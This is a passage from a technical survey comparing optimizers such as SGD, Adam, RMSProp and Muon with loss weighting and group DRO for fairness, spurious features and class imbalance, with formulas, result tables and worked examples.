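RMSProp divides each gradient entry by a running estimate of its size, as Adam does, but does not average the gradient itself. Kolahdouzi, Gunes and Etemad (2025), in *Some Optimizers are More Equal*, argue that this makes it fairer to demographic groups than SGD. Their theory starts with a one-parameter model like the earlier 95/5 example, with squared losses that are lowest at $w = 1$ for one group and at $w = -1$ for the other. Unlike in that example, the groups are equally common in the population, so the fairest solution is $w = 0$. In the training data, their shares are $p_0$ and $p_1$, so the average training loss is lowest at $w = p_0 - p_1$. With shares of 10% and 90%, that is −0.8.

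With one example per step, $w$ never settles completely. In the analysis, its long-run distribution is bell-shaped and centered at $p_0 - p_1$ for both optimizers. RMSProp's distribution is wider, with $1/(2\sqrt{p_0p_1})$ times the variance of SGD's, or 1.67 times for a 10/90 split. RMSProp's $w$ therefore lands near zero more often when the imbalance is large. In 1,000 simulated runs with a 10/90 split, about 10% of the RMSProp runs were within 0.2 of zero, while SGD rarely came that close. With a 30/70 split, the difference was small.

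RMSProp's average solution is just as biased as SGD's, and some runs end even farther from zero, so this theorem does not show that RMSProp corrects the imbalance. Each group's expected loss also rises with the variance, so the minority does slightly worse on average under RMSProp. SGD with a step size 1.67 times as large would have the same distribution in this model.

A second theorem shows that, in a single step, the two groups' updates differ no more under RMSProp than under SGD. A third theorem gives a similar bound for the gap in how often the model predicts a label for each group. The proof of the second theorem assumes that the gradients are noisy and that RMSProp divides them by a number greater than 1. This division shrinks the difference between the groups' updates, but it also shrinks the updates themselves, as a smaller step size would for SGD.

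The experiments are therefore more informative than the theorems. Kolahdouzi and colleagues trained vision transformers on CelebA, FairFace and MS-COCO, three collections of photographs. They measured fairness as a ratio between groups, where 100% means equal treatment. Equalized odds compares true and false positive rates, equal opportunity compares true positive rates, and demographic parity compares how often the model predicts each label. After they tuned the step size, decay rate and batch size on CelebA, the ratios, in percent, were:

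| Measure | Gender, SGD | Gender, Adam | Age, SGD | Age, Adam |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equalized odds | 62.66 | 65.21 | 68.40 | 72.34 |
| Equal opportunity | 96.60 | 99.90 | 97.77 | 99.10 |
| Demographic parity | 60.80 | 73.50 | 95.40 | 98.20 |

RMSProp's ratios were almost the same as Adam's. The advantage of RMSProp and Adam over SGD was statistically significant across ten runs on CelebA. The researchers also removed men from the training data, reducing their share from 42% to 22% and then to 2%. The difference between RMSProp and SGD was largest at 2%, which suggests that the difference depends on the imbalance.

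Two groups with equally low accuracy can have a perfect ratio, so these ratios do not measure worst-group accuracy. Part of the gain may also come from better overall training, since Adam's accuracy was about one point higher than SGD's on CelebA and almost three points higher on FairFace.

The optimizer alone made less difference on tabular data. On AdultCensus, a dataset of census records, the gap in demographic parity between men and women was 12.42 with SGD and 12.19 with Adam. Adam helped there mainly by making an existing fairness method more effective. Adding that method to training reduced the gap to 11.79 with SGD and to 7.00 with Adam.

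Adaptive optimizers were not always fairer in a newer benchmark. Tan, Hu and Zhang (2026), in *Benchmarking Bias Mitigation Toward Fairness Without Harm from Vision to LVLMs*, searched over optimizers, step sizes and other settings on seven image datasets. SGD was better for recognizing wavy hair in CelebA, where the groups are men and women. Adam was better for recognizing malignant skin conditions in Fitz17k, where the groups are lighter and darker skin. The choice of optimizer clearly affected both accuracy and group differences, while batch size, weight decay and network depth mattered less or had inconsistent effects. Kolahdouzi and colleagues trained on facial expressions instead of wavy hair, so the CelebA result does not directly contradict theirs, but it shows that the ranking of optimizers can change even within one collection of photographs.

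Small differences between optimizers can also come from chance, so a comparison based on one run per optimizer is weak evidence. According to a research summary published by the Montreal AI Ethics Institute, Ganesh, Chang and colleagues found that retraining with another random seed can greatly change a model's measured bias, and that the order of the training data is an important cause.

### Group labels in the choice of settings

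Most of these experiments used group labels to choose settings or models, although the optimizers themselves do not use them. Vasudeva and colleagues chose each optimizer's settings by group-balanced accuracy for Colored-MNIST and by worst-group validation accuracy for Dominoes, CelebA and MultiNLI. For CelebA and MultiNLI, they also used worst-group validation accuracy to choose the best checkpoint within each epoch limit. Vasudeva, Lee and colleagues also used it to select models for the four standard benchmarks.

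Tan and colleagues used group labels differently. For ERM, they plotted each model's performance on the two groups, combined the best observed value for each group into an ideal point, and selected the model closest to it. This avoids choosing a model that is equally bad on both groups, but it requires a group label for every validation example.

Tuning all optimizers by worst-group accuracy allows a fair comparison of the best result each can achieve, but it does not show how well they work without group labels, when settings can be selected only by average accuracy. The difference between the two results can be large, as it was for JTT. Showing a benefit without group information would require choosing the step size, regularization and stopping point without it too.

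### When the weaker pattern is spurious or noise

Muon's more even learning helps on Colored-MNIST because the core feature is the weaker pattern. If the spurious feature is weaker instead, gradient descent's preference for strong patterns can protect the network from it. Dragutinović and colleagues describe both cases with a two-layer linear network. Let $s$ be the strength of a pattern in the data and $\sigma(t)$ how much of it the network has learned by time $t$. With very small steps and tiny starting weights,

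$$\text{gradient descent: } \sigma(t) = \frac{s}{1 + \left(\frac{s}{\sigma(0)} - 1\right)e^{-2st}}, \qquad \text{SpecGD: } \sigma(t) = \min(t^2, s)$$

Suppose one pattern has a strength of 3 and another a strength of 1, and both start at 0.001. When gradient descent has learned 99% of the stronger pattern, it has learned 6% of the weaker one. SpecGD finishes learning the weaker pattern before the stronger one. This helps if the weaker pattern is the shape of a digit. If it is a spurious mark in the corner, stopping gradient descent early gives a network that barely uses the mark, whereas SpecGD learns the mark completely before it finishes learning the stronger pattern.

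Dragutinović and colleagues tested the second case by adding a bright pixel to every MNIST training image, in a different position for each digit. They trained a small convolutional network separately with SGD, Adam and Muon, and tested each version on images with and without the pixel. All three networks eventually relied on the pixel, and their accuracy on images without it fell. Before falling, accuracy on those images peaked higher with SGD than with Adam or Muon, because the SGD network relied on the digits alone for longer.

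Making the pixel brighter reversed the order. Above an intensity of about 3.5 (the main experiment used 1), SGD had the lowest peak accuracy, while Muon's hardly fell. The same optimizer can be the best or the worst choice for a task, depending on how strong the spurious feature is.

This may also explain why SGD did worse in the experiment with colored patches, where every training image also contained a spurious mark. A patch of four colored pixels may have been a stronger signal than the single bright pixel. The experiments also used different networks and stopping rules, which may have contributed to the opposite results.

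Dragutinović and colleagues also explain why SpecGD missed the shared structure in their task with seven input and seven output formats. Under gradient descent, the gradients from all combinations of input and output format that use the same path through the network add up, so a path used by many combinations is learned much faster than one used by only a few. SpecGD's equal steps remove this advantage, and the solution the network reaches can then depend on its random starting weights.

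Weak patterns can also be noise. In simulations with a linear network, SpecGD kept taking full-sized steps along patterns it had already learned, even though only small errors remained in the gradient. The learned strengths therefore kept oscillating around their correct values, even with momentum. The network still found the right solution in this simple setting, but the researchers suggest that Muon may be less stable at large step sizes in more complicated networks.

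In the bright-pixel experiment, SGD's advantage depended on stopping at the right time. Finding that time required validation images without the pixel, because the network could classify images with the pixel correctly by using either the digit or the pixel. Getting such images required knowing which feature was spurious. Group weights and group DRO could not have helped, since the training data contained no group in which the pixel was missing or wrong.

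## How do explicit weights and optimizer choice compare directly?

Most imbalanced datasets contain at least some minority examples, so a practitioner can weight the loss, switch the optimizer, or do both. In the simplest case, weights and sign descent cancel class frequency in nearly the same way. Suppose each class $k$ makes up a share $\pi_k$ of the data and has its own loss $f_k$ with its own parameter $w_k$, as in the quadratic that Kunstner and colleagues use to explain Adam. The training loss is $\sum_k \pi_k f_k(w_k)$, and one step of size $\alpha$ changes $w_k$ by

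$$\begin{aligned}
\text{gradient descent:} \quad & -\alpha\,\pi_k f_k'(w_k) \\
\text{gradient descent with weights } 1/\pi_k\text{:} \quad & -\alpha\,\tfrac{1}{\pi_k}\,\pi_k f_k'(w_k) = -\alpha f_k'(w_k) \\
\text{sign descent:} \quad & -\alpha\,\text{sign}(\pi_k f_k'(w_k)) = -\alpha\,\text{sign}(f_k'(w_k))
\end{aligned}$$

The share $\pi_k$ drops out of the last two lines. Weighting requires counting the examples in each class first, while sign descent only discards the size of the gradient. A weighted step still shrinks with the error on the class, but a sign descent step does not.

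Adding class weights to sign descent has no effect here, because multiplying a gradient entry by a positive number leaves its sign unchanged. Under gradient descent, the strength of the weights matters a lot. With the quadratic loss and the largest step size at which the most common class does not overshoot, the error on a class 1,000 times rarer shrinks by 0.1% per step without weights, by 3.2% with weights of $1/\sqrt{\pi_k}$, and by 100% with weights of $1/\pi_k$.

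All of this depends on each class having its own parameters. The output layer of a language model comes close, since it has one row per word. But groups that differ only in a spurious feature share their parameters. Consider a linear classifier with two inputs, a color with values of ±5 and a shape with values of ±1. The shape always agrees with the label, and the color agrees with it in 99% of the examples. Starting from zero, the first step under cross-entropy changes the two coefficients in these proportions:

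| Training | Color | Shape |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient descent, ordinary loss | 4.9 | 1 |
| Sign descent, ordinary loss | 1 | 1 |
| Gradient descent, balanced group weights | 0 | 1 |
| Sign descent, balanced group weights | 0 | 1 |

Sign descent removes the color's initial advantage, but the classifier still learns the color. Balanced group weights prevent the classifier from learning it in this step, because the color disagrees with the label in half of the weighted data. Weights therefore change what the classifier learns under sign descent when the groups share parameters.

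### A different solution or a different path

Weights and optimizers also differ in how they can affect the final solution. If a model cannot fit every example, the weights determine which compromise has the lowest loss. If that loss has a single minimum, every optimizer that converges reaches it.

The three-class linear model of Vasudeva and colleagues, with class shares of 50%, 30% and 20%, shows both effects. Under the ordinary loss, gradient descent and SpecGD end at components of 0.80, 0.71 and 0.62. With inverse-frequency weights, each class counts as a third of the data, and all three components end at 0.73. The losses on the three classes are:

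| Training | 50% class | 30% class | 20% class |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary loss, either optimizer, run to the end | 0.115 | 0.138 | 0.169 |
| Ordinary loss, SpecGD stopped after 62 steps | 0.144 | 0.144 | 0.146 |
| Balanced weights, either optimizer, run to the end | 0.136 | 0.136 | 0.136 |

SpecGD passes through a nearly balanced solution on its way to an unbalanced one, so it gives a balanced result only if training stops at the right time. Even then, the weighted solution has a lower loss on every class in this example. Weights also make gradient descent learn the three components at equal speed, though slowly. Changing the optimizer can still speed up training once the weights are in place. Gradient descent takes about 218 steps to reduce the remaining distance to 37%, while SpecGD with the same weights finishes in 73 steps.

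Deep networks have many solutions with low training loss, so a different path can also lead to a different solution.

### The margin that each optimizer favors

When a network fits every training example, the roles change. Loss weights lose their influence as the margins grow, but the choice of optimizer can still affect the limit. For a linear classifier on separable data, training converges in direction to a solution of

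$$\min_W \|W\| \quad \text{subject to} \quad y_i \langle W, X_i\rangle \ge 1 \text{ for all } i$$

where $X_i$ is an input, $y_i = \pm 1$ its label, and the norm depends on the optimizer. For gradient descent it is the ordinary length of the parameter vector (the ℓ2 norm, called the Frobenius norm for a matrix). *The Implicit Bias of Adam on Separable Data* (2024) proves that for Adam it is the largest absolute entry (the ℓ∞ norm), provided that the step size shrinks toward zero slowly enough. For idealized Muon, with an exact singular value decomposition, it is the largest singular value, as *Implicit Bias of Spectral Descent and Muon on Multiclass Separable Data* (2025) shows.

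Whether a different norm helps the minority depends on the data. Suppose all the training examples are copies of one majority example, with 16 core inputs of 0.25 each and one spurious input of 2. A minority example has the same core inputs, but its spurious input is $-2$. Gradient descent gives each input a coefficient proportional to its value in the training example, so the minority example's score is proportional to $16 \times 0.25^2 - 2^2 = -3$, and the model misclassifies it. Sign descent gives all the inputs equal coefficients, so the score is proportional to $16 \times 0.25 - 2 = 2$, and the model classifies the example correctly.

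The results reverse if the core signal is the single large input and the spurious signal is the 16 small ones. Gradient descent is then right and sign descent is wrong. No loss weight could change either outcome, because the training data contain no minority examples.

The limits also apply to idealized optimizers, and practical versions can behave differently. Wu, Mansouri and Zhu (2026), in *From Spectral to Frobenius*, prove that Muon with its usual approximations tends to the same solution as gradient descent. Before the Newton–Schulz iterations, Muon divides the gradient $G$ by $\|G\|_F + \varepsilon$, where $\varepsilon$ is a small constant, $10^{-7}$ by default. Late in training, $\|G\|_F$ falls far below $\varepsilon$, so the division no longer brings the gradient to a standard size. The iterations then receive tiny singular values, which they multiply by a nearly constant factor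 instead of making them equal:

$$\text{update} \approx \frac{a_K}{\varepsilon}\, G$$

Here $a_K$ is the factor by which $K$ iterations multiply a very small singular value. With the standard coefficients and five iterations, it is $3.4445^5$, or about 485. The update is therefore an ordinary gradient step with a very large step size.

Wu and colleagues demonstrate this with a single training example, the diagonal matrix with entries 2 and 1. The ratio of the maximum-margin solution's entries is 2 under the Frobenius norm and 1 under the spectral norm. With five iterations and any positive $\varepsilon$, the ratio moved toward 2 during 500,000 updates, and sooner for larger $\varepsilon$. Setting $\varepsilon$ to zero did not produce the spectral solution either, because the ratio stayed at about 0.62, which gave the weaker direction the larger coefficient.

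More iterations can restore the spectral limit. Wu and colleagues prove that, for a simpler, cubic version of the polynomial, increasing the number of iterations with the logarithm of the training step is enough. Their schedule requires 57 iterations per update at step 100,000, compared with the usual five. The proofs cover only linear classifiers trained on the whole dataset at every step.

Adam can also lose its usual ℓ∞ limit. *Implicit Bias of Per-sample Adam on Separable Data* (2025) proves that, on one family of structured datasets, Adam converges to the ℓ∞ solution when each step uses the full dataset, but to the ℓ2 solution when each step uses one example. SGD converges to the ℓ2 solution at any batch size. Adam and Muon may therefore favor the same solution as gradient descent at the very end of training, so their more even learning earlier on is the safer reason to expect them to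 help minority groups.

### A direct test with a spurious feature

Vasudeva and colleagues compared weights and optimizers on their version of Colored-MNIST. They trained the same network with ordinary and weighted cross-entropy, using normalized momentum descent and Muon. Because 99% of the training images are in the majority groups, balancing requires weighting each minority image 99 times as heavily as a majority image.

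With weights, normalized momentum descent raised the accuracy on both groups at the same rate. Very early in training, it also did better than Muon with the ordinary loss. Muon with weights did better still. Vasudeva and colleagues conclude that Muon has an effect similar to that of weights but weaker, and that it doesn't require knowing each group's share of the data.

The toy classifier with color and shape offers an explanation. Muon learns shape about as soon as color, but it still learns color. Balanced weights remove the link between color and label from the loss, so the loss no longer favors learning color first, even with an optimizer that learns strong patterns fastest. Muon may help further because digit shapes consist of many patterns of different strengths, which it learns more evenly.

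The test conditions favored weights. Every step used the whole dataset, so large weights could not make the gradient vary from batch to batch, as they do in ordinary training, and the group labels were exact. The test also covered only one artificial dataset and did not include Adam with weights or group DRO.

### A direct test with rare classes

Kunstner and colleagues tested class weights on four problems with heavy-tailed classes. They trained with SGD or full-batch gradient descent, both with momentum, and weighted the loss by $1/\sqrt{\pi_k}$ or $1/\pi_k$. They then measured the ordinary, unweighted training loss:

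| Problem | Data per step | Weights of $1/\sqrt{\pi_k}$ | Weights of $1/\pi_k$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear model, artificial data | Full dataset | Helped | Helped |
| Convolutional network, barcoded MNIST | Full dataset | Helped, with spikes in the loss | Helped |
| Small transformer, Penn Treebank text | Batches | Helped | Hurt |
| ResNet-18, heavy-tailed ImageNet | Batches | Helped | Hurt |

Adam performed no better with the weighted loss than with the ordinary loss. SGD and Adam performed about equally well with the weighted loss.

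Kunstner and colleagues attribute the harm from full inverse-frequency weights to the change of objective. This effect can be large for text, because the next word is often uncertain. Suppose a phrase precedes a common word 90% of the time and a word 1,000 times rarer the other 10%. A model that minimizes the ordinary loss predicts these probabilities and has an average loss of 0.33 on this phrase. With weights of $1/\pi_k$, the prediction that minimizes the weighted loss gives the common word a probability of only 0.9%, and the unweighted loss rises to 4.2. With $1/\sqrt{\pi_k}$, the probability is 22% and the unweighted loss is 1.4. These milder weights still distort the prediction, but little enough that faster progress on rare words can outweigh the distortion for a while.

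Another possible cause is that large weights make the gradient vary more from batch to batch. Full inverse-frequency weights helped on the two problems that used the full dataset in every step and hurt on the two that used batches. But there were only four problems, and they also differed in data and network, so the experiment cannot separate the effect of this variation from the effect of changing the objective.

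### Why weights helped Muon but not Adam

The two tests seem to disagree about whether weights are useful on top of a modern optimizer because they measured different things. Vasudeva and colleagues measured test accuracy on a minority group, which group weights are meant to improve. Kunstner and colleagues measured the unweighted training loss, which Adam with the ordinary loss already minimizes directly. Weights can lower that loss only by speeding up training, and Adam has already removed most of the delay on rare classes.

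The kind of imbalance also differed. Rare words have their own parameters in the output layer, where a positive weight barely affects the sign of the gradient. In Colored-MNIST, majority and minority images push the same parameters in opposite directions, so weights can reverse the sign of the total gradient or bring it to zero.

Weights can still help Adam learn rare classes early, as they did in the MNIST experiment by Zhao and Thrampoulidis. The finding that weights do not help Adam therefore applies to average training loss and does not rule out gains for a minority.

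### Normalizing the gradient of each class

Between fixed weights and a new optimizer lies a method that uses class labels but takes the strength of the correction from the gradients. In *A Theoretical Analysis of the Learning Dynamics under Class Imbalance*, Francazi, Baity-Jesi and Lucchi scale each class's gradient to length 1 before adding them up. For two classes with losses $L_0$ and $L_1$, the update is

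$$\theta \leftarrow \theta - \eta\left(\frac{\nabla L_0}{\|\nabla L_0\|} + \frac{\nabla L_1}{\|\nabla L_1\|}\right)$$

If $\alpha$ is the angle between the two gradients, a small step changes the loss of class 0 by about $-\eta\,\|\nabla L_0\|\,(1+\cos\alpha)$, and the formula for class 1 has the same form. Both losses therefore fall unless the gradients point in exactly opposite directions. With gradient descent, one loss can rise even when the gradients are not exactly opposite.

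In a full-batch test with a 60 to 1 imbalance, gradient descent soon misclassified every minority example. Within about 200 epochs, the normalized method passed the best result gradient descent reached in 3,500 epochs. It also did better on balanced test data.

Normalization adjusts as the network fits the majority and the majority's gradient shrinks, whereas weights based on class counts stay the same. It also adjusts to classes that are hard for reasons other than their size.

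A drawback is that the method does not favor a particular compromise between the groups. In the earlier one-parameter example, 95% of the data favor $\theta = 1$ and 5% favor $\theta = -1$. At any point between these values, the two normalized gradients cancel exactly and training stops. A run that starts at 0 stays there, and one that starts at 3 stops near 1, the majority's best value. Francazi and colleagues note that the stopping points do not depend on the imbalance and that the solutions may vary more as a result.

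In experiments with small batches, normalization alone did not stop accuracy on the minority class from dropping at the start of training. A batch of 122 examples with a 60 to 1 imbalance contains about two from the minority. Their average gradient can point far from the class's true direction, and normalization corrects only its length. Filling each batch with equal numbers from every class prevented the drop, with or without normalization. Adding normalization to equal batches improved results in some experiments but not consistently.

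### When tuning the ordinary pipeline is enough

Better ordinary training can also make special losses less useful. Shwartz-Ziv, Goldblum and colleagues (2023), in *Simplifying Neural Network Training Under Class Imbalance*, tuned standard components such as batch size, image augmentation (random changes to the training images) and label smoothing. They then used the same routine for every method, trained on imbalanced classes and tested on balanced ones. With the largest class 100 times the size of the smallest, test accuracy in percent was:

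| Method | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | CINIC-10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | 84.9 | 47.7 | 78.6 |
| Class weights | 81.8 | 42.1 | 71.4 |
| Class resampling | 82.1 | 42.8 | 72.1 |
| Focal loss | 83.2 | 47.1 | 74.9 |
| LDAM with weights added late in training | 84.9 | 47.2 | 76.0 |

CINIC-10 is a larger dataset with the same ten classes as CIFAR-10. Plain class weights did worse than ERM on every image dataset in the study, though the gaps were below one point on the skin lesion photographs, eye scans and satellite images.

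Shwartz-Ziv and colleagues checked that ERM fitted all the training data, so its good results reflect better generalization, not faster fitting of rare classes. Several of their findings suggest that overfitting is the main problem. Small batches helped much more on imbalanced data than on balanced data, even though many of them contained no minority examples. Accuracy on rare classes was best for a network of about 20 million parameters and fell for larger ones, while accuracy on balanced data kept rising with size.

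Sharpness-aware minimization, an optimizer, can also be modified to use class labels. The standard version moves the parameters a short distance in the direction that raises the loss, then computes the gradient there, which favors solutions whose loss stays low when the parameters change slightly. The modified version moves farther for rare classes, to leave more room around their few examples. Used alone, it raised accuracy from ERM's 84.9% to 85.4% on CIFAR-10 but lowered it from 47.7% to 47.1% on CIFAR-100. The best results, 86.0% and 48.9%, came from combining it with an additional training task that needs no labels and a method that turns majority-class images into minority-class ones.

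The comparison may understate what weights can do, because all the methods shared one routine and the best regularization for a weighted loss can differ from the best one for ERM. A milder imbalance should also be easier, yet on CIFAR-10 ERM was slightly less accurate with a 50-fold imbalance (84.2%) than with a 100-fold one (84.9%), and accuracy with class weights was more than two points lower. A difference of a point or two between methods is therefore weak evidence that one is better. The study tested rare classes, not hidden groups, where a well-tuned network can still rely on a spurious feature.

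### Why separate papers cannot rank group DRO against Muon

No published study appears to compare group DRO with a switch to Adam or Muon on the same benchmark under a common protocol. Comparing scores across papers is not a reliable substitute, because the results for ERM itself vary too much between them. On Waterbirds, the worst-group accuracy of tuned ERM ranged from 63.7% in the experiments of Sagawa and colleagues to 85.5% in those of Idrissi and colleagues.

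A difference of that size can change the ranking. Group DRO reached 91.4% on Waterbirds in the experiments of Sagawa and colleagues, 18 points above Adam's 73.4% in *The Rich and the Simple*, but ordinary training with a wider search for good settings would have closed two thirds of that gap. Results on rare classes have the same problem. On CIFAR-10 with a 100-fold imbalance, the best class-balanced loss of Cui and colleagues reached 74.6% accuracy, ten points below ERM in the later study by Shwartz-Ziv and colleagues, which used a different network and training routine.

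The stopping rule matters as much as the settings. Sagawa and colleagues used the same penalties and stopping rule for every method, so comparisons within their study are fair, but a Muon run with a different penalty and stopping rule cannot be compared directly with their results. Methods may also rank differently on different datasets. Shwartz-Ziv and colleagues found that a method's accuracy on CIFAR-10 correlated at only 0.03 to 0.19 with its accuracy on three real-world datasets.

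A fair test would train models with SGD, Adam and Muon, using each optimizer with the ordinary loss, group weights and group DRO. It would tune the step size and regularization separately for all nine combinations and apply the same stopping rule to each. Repeating the tuning without group labels would show how much of each method's gain depends on tuning with them.

### Which remedy suits which situation?

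Re-weighting and the choice of optimizer can both amplify label noise. If a minority makes up 10% of the data and a tenth of its labels are wrong, those mislabeled examples are 1% of the data. Balancing the groups raises their share of the loss weight to 5%. Adam and Muon do not change the loss, but they take larger steps for weak patterns, including those that are only noise.

Group DRO also has a weakness early in training, when a few noisy examples can determine which group appears worst. To guard against this, *Breaking Spurious Correlations via Generative Randomization and Cross-Variant Self-Supervised Learning* (2026) describes keeping all group weights equal for the first few epochs and letting them adapt only once the classifier is stable.

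Besides noise, the choice depends on which labels are available and how long training lasts:

| Situation | Weights or group DRO | Adam or Muon |
|---|---|---|
| Group labels known | Act directly on the minority; balanced groups remove a shortcut's advantage in the loss | Can add to the effect of weights, as Muon did on Colored-MNIST |
| Group labels unknown | Class weights still correct rare classes, but not imbalance between groups within a class | Run without group labels, but tuning for the worst group still needs them |
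| Early stopping | Weights have a strong effect, and group DRO made its largest gains here | Often have their largest lead over SGD on rare patterns, including spurious ones |
| Interpolation | Fixed weights and group DRO lose most of their effect without strong regularization | Can favor a different solution, for better or worse; in linear models, practical versions may approach that of gradient descent |
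| Noisy minority | Strong weights amplify wrong labels; milder weights or a delayed start reduce the risk | Learn weak patterns sooner even if they are noise |
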